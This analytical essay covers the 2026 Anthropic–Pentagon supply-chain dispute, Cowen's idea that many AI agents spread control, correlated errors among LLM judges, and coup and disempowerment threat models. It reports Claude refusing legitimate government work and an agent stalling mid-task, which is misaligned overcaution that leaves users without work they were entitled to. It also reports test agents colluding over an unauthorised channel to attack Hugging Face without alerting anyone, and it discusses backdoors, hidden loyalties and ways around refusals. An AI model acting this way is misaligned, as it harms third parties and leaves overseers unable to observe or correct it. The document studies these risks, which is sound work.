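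Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department didn't want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, Security Management reported. If that was true, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about what the military should do with autonomous weapons than about whether a supplier could hold the military to that position.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one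 implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He publicly refused the terms, and Anthropic offered to help the department move to another provider.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

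### Could Anthropic reach a deployed copy?

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

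Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, contradicted this in court filings, writing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or otherwise influence military operations (AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how a deployment works, relying largely on his evidence.

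Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once the department approves the model, the copy doesn't change, so it can't degrade on its own. Anthropic can't log in to it, read the prompts, alter the weights or shut it down.

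Anthropic also can't patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. The department decides whether and when to install it.

The government offered no evidence against this account. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned interference during an operation and discussed only the risk of updates. By summer, government lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

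The evidence that Anthropic was powerless over its model is about as strong as public evidence about a classified network gets. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and no independent expert inspected the classified systems. But the government controls those systems and had audited Anthropic's technology for intrusions, and its lawyers had good reason to reveal any backdoor they knew of.

The court's finding applies only to models on national security systems. Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, but the suspension could not have affected an approved copy on such a system.

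Anthropic also had limited means of learning how the military used Claude. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had raised this with a software vendor that supported the department, and the model itself had reported nothing. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Without such information, a company can hardly check whether its customer is keeping to a contract.

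### What a trained refusal can still do

Claude can refuse a request without any connection to Anthropic, because its training to refuse is stored in its weights. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarise an intercepted message about a planned killing. Claude might decline if it was trained to avoid helping with violence and the prompt doesn't make clear that the analyst wants to prevent the killing. This could happen even though nobody at Anthropic knows about the request or would have objected to it.

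The military did run into refusals like this. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record describes Claude declining some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built Claude Gov to handle more of this work.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC needed Anthropic's help, and the company worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin's order doesn't specify whether the refusals came from Claude's training or from the separate safeguards around the commercial version.

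The department can work around a refusal on its own by explaining the task's purpose in the standing instructions, splitting the task into smaller parts, or sending the refused part to another company's model. It would normally need Anthropic to remove the refusal from the weights, whereas a Chinese military unit with an open-weight model could try to train it away itself. Refusals cause more trouble in an agent than in a chatbot. If an agent planning a supply convoy stops at step 31 of 40, the officer waiting for the plan may not notice for some time.

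However, trained refusals are poorly suited to enforcing Anthropic's two prohibitions, because Claude has only the text it is given. If someone asks it to match 10,000 phone numbers with names, the request may not show that the people are Americans or that another program will repeat it for a million more. If the task is to rank five vehicles by threat, the text may not show whether an officer will review the list or a drone will fire at the first vehicle on it. A determined user could build either of the forbidden systems from steps that look harmless. Anthropic's training can therefore obstruct legitimate work without reliably preventing the uses that worry the company most, so it still wanted a contract.

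The government later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by secretly training it to behave badly in certain situations. This argument is technically sounder than the claim about switching Claude off, because poisoning wouldn't require any access after delivery.

Lin answered that the government had no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that it controlled the installation of new models. The first point matters in court but is less reassuring to an engineer, who can't test every situation. A stronger objection is that any maker of a closed model could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This shared risk is a reason to test every supplier's models more carefully, but it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic. A company planning secret sabotage would also be unlikely to spend three months openly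 explaining its objections and offering to leave.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her order didn't cover the designation before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and on 8 April that court declined to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges saw the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk and didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

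In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

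The following week, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. His statement was correct under the second statute.

That statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers manipulation by "any person", hostile or not. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble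 intentions", and pointed to the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

Lin's finding about access and the majority's concern about design are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off inside the military's network, but it does decide what to teach Claude before delivery. The majority is right that this is a real power, but every maker of a language model has it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, and on that reading almost any choice in training could count. In its 13 October petition for a rehearing, Anthropic objected that the ruling could extend a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor.

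The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and prevents contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The restrictions seem inconsistent with the government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the department, began deploying Mythos around April.

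On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending and the dispute had not been settled. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Congress may also change the law. By July its defence bill for the following year included a ban on designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

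### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

When Anthropic refused, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but Scientific American reported that their models weren't yet running on classified networks. After the break with Anthropic, OpenAI made a new deal to supply the department (JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*). Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted one.

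A company that accepts that clause may still have at least as much practical power as Anthropic had. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, so his verdict is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's power depends more on who operates the layer. If OpenAI does, it may be able to see and block some military requests, which Anthropic never could. If the department does, OpenAI has given up the contractual limits without gaining any technical control.

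The department could replace Anthropic with other suppliers, though not quickly. Officials had 180 days from early March to remove the company's products. In September the department said it had stopped using them, including in Maven, Palantir's system for analysing military intelligence. Until then, the existing copies could have kept working even if Anthropic had stopped cooperating.

The table shows what each side could do to Claude on the department's classified systems.

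| Power | Anthropic | Department of War and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Trained Claude's general behaviour; prohibited two uses by contract | Wrote the prompts and assigned the tasks |
| Observe | Could not see prompts or risk scores | Could monitor use on their own systems |
| Stop | Could not shut down a deployed copy; could refuse to supply new models | Could switch it off or remove it |
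| Change | Could train a replacement model | Could change the harness; department decided whether to install a new model |
| Replace | Offered to help with the move to another supplier | Removed Claude and turned to other suppliers |
| Compel | Could only ask a court to restrain the government | Department threatened to force supply; barred contractors from using Claude in its work |

### Who should decide what a military model may do

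The government's best argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may lawfully do, and that courts and later elections can correct them. Nobody elected Amodei, and although his two limits may be sensible, another supplier could use the same principle to impose limits that most citizens would reject. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

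The Justice Department warned that Anthropic's restrictions could create uncertainty about how the military may use Claude and risk disabling systems during operations, The Jerusalem Post reported. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time to wait for the company's approval.

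Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining to sell a product for two uses it considered unsafe, not trying to command anyone. An engineer might likewise refuse to certify a bridge for trucks heavier than it was built to carry. A model may be unreliable for a use even if that use is lawful, and Anthropic knows more than the department about how its models fail. The company also can't see or stop misuse after it hands over a copy, so it has to set any limits before delivery.

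The strength of the democratic argument depends largely on whether the government has another supplier. Several companies were willing to accept the department's terms, so Anthropic's refusal caused some months of delay and some inconvenience, but the department kept its power to decide. The refusal therefore fell far short of the veto Hegseth described. If every capable company refused together, they could prevent an elected government from doing something lawful, and the democratic argument would be much stronger.

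Even then, compelling a company might not achieve what the government wants. An order under the Defense Production Act could fairly easily set aside the two prohibitions in the contract, but it wouldn't make Claude more reliable at choosing targets. Removing unwanted refusals from the weights would require the company's engineers to train a new model, and the government would depend on careful work from people it had forced to do it.

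The department was entitled to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic was entitled to refuse the new terms. Punishing Anthropic's unrelated customers is much harder to defend, and the government's lawyers didn't defend it. Congress could settle the underlying disagreement better than a contract can, by deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Such a law would bind the department whichever company's model it used.

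## Whether reliance on many agents spreads control

Both sides in the Pentagon dispute knew which model they were arguing about. In a March 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen considered a future government that relies on many agents from many companies. He suspected that such a government might end up with nobody clearly in charge, and he thought this could work reasonably well.

### Cowen's argument in steps

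Cowen's argument, which he put mostly as questions, begins with the developer. Butterfly Effect's staff use more and more agents, some from other companies, so the people who run Manus take part of their direction from systems they don't control.

This has begun to happen. Butterfly Effect says its managers use Manus to set priorities and assign work. Manus has run on other companies' models since its launch. Developers also rely on models during training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how companies increasingly use language models as judges, which pick the better of two answers so that a new model can learn from the choice. If a developer rents its judge from another company, that company's model influences what the developer's model learns.

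Next, officials come to rely on what agents collect, interpret and recommend. There is some evidence for this too. Futian's agents recommend decisions on permits, and judges in Shenzhen work from drafts that a model wrote. But the published accounts don't include how often officials overrule these systems, so it isn't yet clear whether officials depend on them.

Cowen then assumes that no single party directs all the agents. That is true of the world market, where an American company can't instruct a Chinese company's agents. It's less true of a single government office. Futian's 2026 agents came from one contractor and used one harness, and the district could switch them off.

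Finally, he assumes that the agents will limit one another and the Party, as buyers and sellers do in an economy. He calls this a "spontaneous order", meaning an arrangement that works without anyone designing it. Bond markets are a loose historical precedent. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Substack, points out that they still restrain government spending in ways that no opposition party can match. But bond investors restrain a government by refusing to lend it money. An agent has no comparable threat, because a committee that ignores its advice can still ask it for something else the next day.

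If the argument holds, a seat on the Party's Central Committee, which formally elects the top leadership, might become much less important. Cowen wonders whether the Party will foresee this and try to prevent it, or whether a few of its members might quietly let it happen. He expects the agents to keep supplying China with clean water, for example, and isn't predicting a disaster.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that no single entity, including the AI itself, should be in charge of a world with AI, and credits much of America's success to checks and balances. But American courts and legislatures have legal powers over one another, and agents don't gain such powers just by being numerous.

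### How much five advisers are worth

Agents can correct each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose a county office asks five agents whether a chemical plant's safety report is sound. If all five overlook the same faulty valve, the office learns no more than it would from one.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r. At r = 0, one adviser's error is no guide to whether another has erred, and at r = 1 all of them err together. If n advisers have an average correlation of r, they are worth

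n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging estimates. If each adviser's error has a variance of v, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. When every pair has a correlation of r, that variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally reliable.

Five advisers are therefore worth about 2.8 independent ones at r = 0.2 and 1.2 at r = 0.8. Hiring more can never raise the total above 1/r, so at r = 0.8 even a thousand advisers are worth less than 1.25 independent ones.

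*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes the averaging of errors, and fits the raw average exactly only when every adviser's errors vary by the same amount. The formula doesn't give the chance that a majority vote is wrong. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how the errors coincide. In a simple model, each of the five agents is wrong 20% of the time. With probability r they all give the same answer, as if they were one agent, and otherwise they answer independently.

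| Correlation | Worth in independent advisers | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 17.2% | 16.0% |

A modest correlation between the agents' errors makes a majority vote somewhat less reliable and unanimous agreement much less reliable. Five agents would all be wrong about once in 3,100 cases if their errors were independent, but about once in 25 at r = 0.2. An official who reads every report on which the agents disagree and signs whenever they all agree would miss nearly half of the majority's errors at r = 0.2, and more than 90% of them at r = 0.8. Real agents won't follow this model exactly, and Hossain and colleagues found that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the average correlation.

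### Why agents make the same mistakes

Two agents built on the same model share its weights, so if the model has a false belief about pressure valves, both agents have it, even if different companies sell them under different names. A different harness might catch the error, for instance by making the agent look up the regulations, but it doesn't remove the belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same tools may also fail together.

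Different models can also share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public text and because developers train models on the answers of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby says "Everybody distills everybody" in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations.

Sensible choices by individual buyers can make this worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier finding that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because the decision-makers all fail in the same cases. If every Chinese ministry bought the most accurate model available, each would probably get better advice, but they would all miss the same things.

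Researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap, mostly by using the models as judges. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how the two sentences in each pair were logically related, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops.

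| Panel | Source | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |
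| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |

Buying agents from rival companies helps less than one would expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one provider and those from several. GPT, Claude and Grok were right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

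Kohli's panel matters most for Cowen's argument because it included Chinese models (DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen) as well as American ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes, so people were also far from fully independent, but much closer to it than the models were.

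None of these questions concerned Chinese politics, where Chinese and American models do give different answers. A Party office that consulted both would get a real second opinion on Chinese politics, but it is least likely to ask an American model about that subject.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

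Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked people at random. Some of that fifth were presumably weak candidates, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But an applicant whom one model undervalues can't count on another employer's model to rank them higher. Similarly, if one office's agent ranks a resident's complaint as unimportant, the next office's agent could do the same.

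### How far the measurements go

Models that fail on the same questions don't necessarily share a flaw, because the questions may just be hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the estimated similarity between models can virtually disappear, depending on what the analyst counts as independent behaviour. Kohli tried to allow for shared difficulty by simulating independent judges who found the same questions hard. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the main panel's shortfall, and at most about a third in any of the datasets with a finer measure of difficulty. That measure was based on how much people disagreed, so it would miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models. Jo's objection is a good reason not to treat the estimates as precise, but it probably doesn't show that nine models are worth nine independent opinions.

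A more important limitation is that these studies tested short answers rather than long tasks, such as having five agents spend a week planning a city's budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence of shared failures among agents in actual use as still limited. Agents with different tools and files might be more independent of each other than their underlying models are, or they might be less independent because they copy each other's reports.

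Panels can also be useful when their members are far from independent. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its individual judges. A buyer can get more independence by mixing strong and weak models, as the fourth row of the table suggests, but this may not improve accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). Most government offices would probably choose the three strong models to get the best answers.

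### Disagreement needs a person who can use it

Even independent agents aren't a check if nobody can tell which of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of them, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A competent lawyer reading all 15 answers could often have picked out the right one, but an official who had stopped learning the law and relied on the agents instead would have had to go with the majority.

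*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, notes that an agent tends to assume that another agent's request has been properly approved. If a planning bureau's agent asks a land office's agent to release a file, the second agent may comply even though no official at either office approved the request. Each agent also keeps only part of the history, so there may be no single record that explains how a decision was made.

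Language models also seem better at agreeing than at differing. In the games that *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes, models were far better than people at settling on the same action but far worse at choosing different ones. A system of checks and balances needs both abilities, but it depends more on the ability to differ.

### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents acting together without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the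 investigation dates the events to 7–13 July.

The agents were the first to have the information. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous online explainer, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent questioned whether it should take part in the attack or other cheating, and quotes three that considered warning humans. At least one agent refused to take part. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found no evidence that any agent tried to warn anyone. Some agents had rightly objected, but their objections made no difference because they never reached a person.

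Hugging Face noticed the attack but didn't know who was behind it. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, says in the CFR podcast that the company suspected Chinese hackers and called the FBI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, says that OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

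OpenAI ran the test, so it was best placed to stop the agents, but it linked them to the attack only a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no control over the test. Of the six powers, OpenAI had the power to stop its agents throughout, but it failed to observe them.

These agents all came from one company, so the incident can't show how agents from many companies would behave. It does show that having 1,200 agents doesn't by itself make them check one another. Mallaby says Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to investigate the attack, so the victim of one company's agents could turn to a model from another country. Cowen could fairly cite this, since it is the closest thing in the episode to his checks and balances. But people still had to decide to investigate and to choose a model that wasn't OpenAI's.

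The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note, but OpenAI had defined the period in question. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases and let outsiders examine the worst ones. Such a system would be a more dependable check than hoping one agent will report another.

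### An order that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept much of Cowen's description of the future but are far more worried by it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes and carry out the orders. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose influence in both ways. This could happen without any agent disobeying anyone.

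Their argument directly challenges Cowen's comparison with an economy. An economy that nobody directs can still reliably sell people coffee, because they have money to spend and mostly earn it by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and roughly 60% of output goes to labour. An order made up of agents wouldn't have this built-in incentive to provide what people want. Cowen expects alignment to keep such an order safe, but Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They expect the worst outcome if several parts of society go wrong in a correlated way, so shared errors would add to the danger.

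Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to dictatorships as well. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse an order or join a revolt. They compare a state that runs on AI to one that lives on oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. AI also tempts leaders because, if they can control it, it doesn't take bribes, build up a rival power base or object on principle. Over time, politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who wanted to review the results might need more AI to do so. In China, the Central Committee could go on approving every decision even though AI was making them.

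The weakest part of this account is probably how capable it assumes AI will become. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI may well keep improving, but an agent that checks seven permit documents is far less capable than the AI a state would need to manage without its officials, soldiers and taxpayers.

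Cowen could also reply that agents are easier to dismiss than people. Futian added DeepSeek to its existing system within weeks of R1's release, and when Chinese authorities worried about OpenClaw, they told staff to report it and sometimes to remove it. This is a good answer as long as someone can still do the agent's job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If a district stops training permit inspectors in 2027, it could still switch off its agents in 2032, but it might then be unable to issue permits.

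Competition may not force the Party to hand over decisions either. A company that insists on careful human review may lose customers to one that doesn't, but Futian's residents can't apply to another government for their permits. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing for the PLA, where the competitive pressure is stronger. If an enemy's software really could assess thousands of scenarios in under a minute, a commander who insisted on reading each one would be at a disadvantage.

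### Many agents under one commander

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also starts from the fact that rulers need other people's cooperation. It describes how one leader or a small group could use AI to seize power without it. A coup has usually required soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running afterwards, and any of them could refuse or warn others. Agents could replace many of these people.

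Davidson and colleagues identify three main ways this could happen. A leader could fill an army or a government with AI personally loyal to that leader. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into models that others then deploy. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI.

Copies of one model make poor advisers because they tend to miss the same things, but that uniformity would also make them dependable subordinates. A plotter who secretly changed one set of weights could affect every office that used it. If several companies sold agents built on those weights, an official who counted the companies would wrongly think that control was widely spread.

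The military cases support this worry more than they support Cowen's view. Anthropic was willing to sue its own government, but it could do little to stop a commander who already had a copy of Claude.

A PLA commander who replaced most of his staff with agents would need to persuade or deceive fewer people to get around the political commissar. The Party's general secretary could similarly use agents to bypass the Central Committee. That would also make Party membership less important, though not in the way Cowen had in mind. The Party would still rule China, but far fewer of its members would have any say.

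A leader who tried this would have to trust the agents a great deal. The leader would have pushed aside the people who could have supervised the agents, and so would find it hard to tell whether they were still obeying. An attempt to seize power through agents could therefore end with the agents in control. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups tend to accept large risks.

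Open-weight models make it harder for a plotter to keep sole access, because rivals can download similar models. Those rivals would still need enough chips to run them and, more importantly, a way into the systems that command soldiers or move money. A general who controls the army's network has a large advantage over a rival with the same model on a laptop.

Davidson and colleagues suggest safeguards such as models that refuse to help with a coup, tests for secret loyalties and shared access to the most powerful systems. Copying a model's weights would also copy its refusals, but whoever holds the weights can try to train them away, as Perplexity did with R1's political refusals. Shared access seems more robust, as long as the people who share it answer to different superiors.

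A local government could apply the same principle. Chongqing already uses a model to check how its officials handle incidents. If those officials also use a model to handle the incidents, the city should use a different one for the checks, and somebody outside the department should read the cases where the two models disagree. That person should also read a sample of the cases where they agree, because two models can make the same mistake even when they come from different companies.
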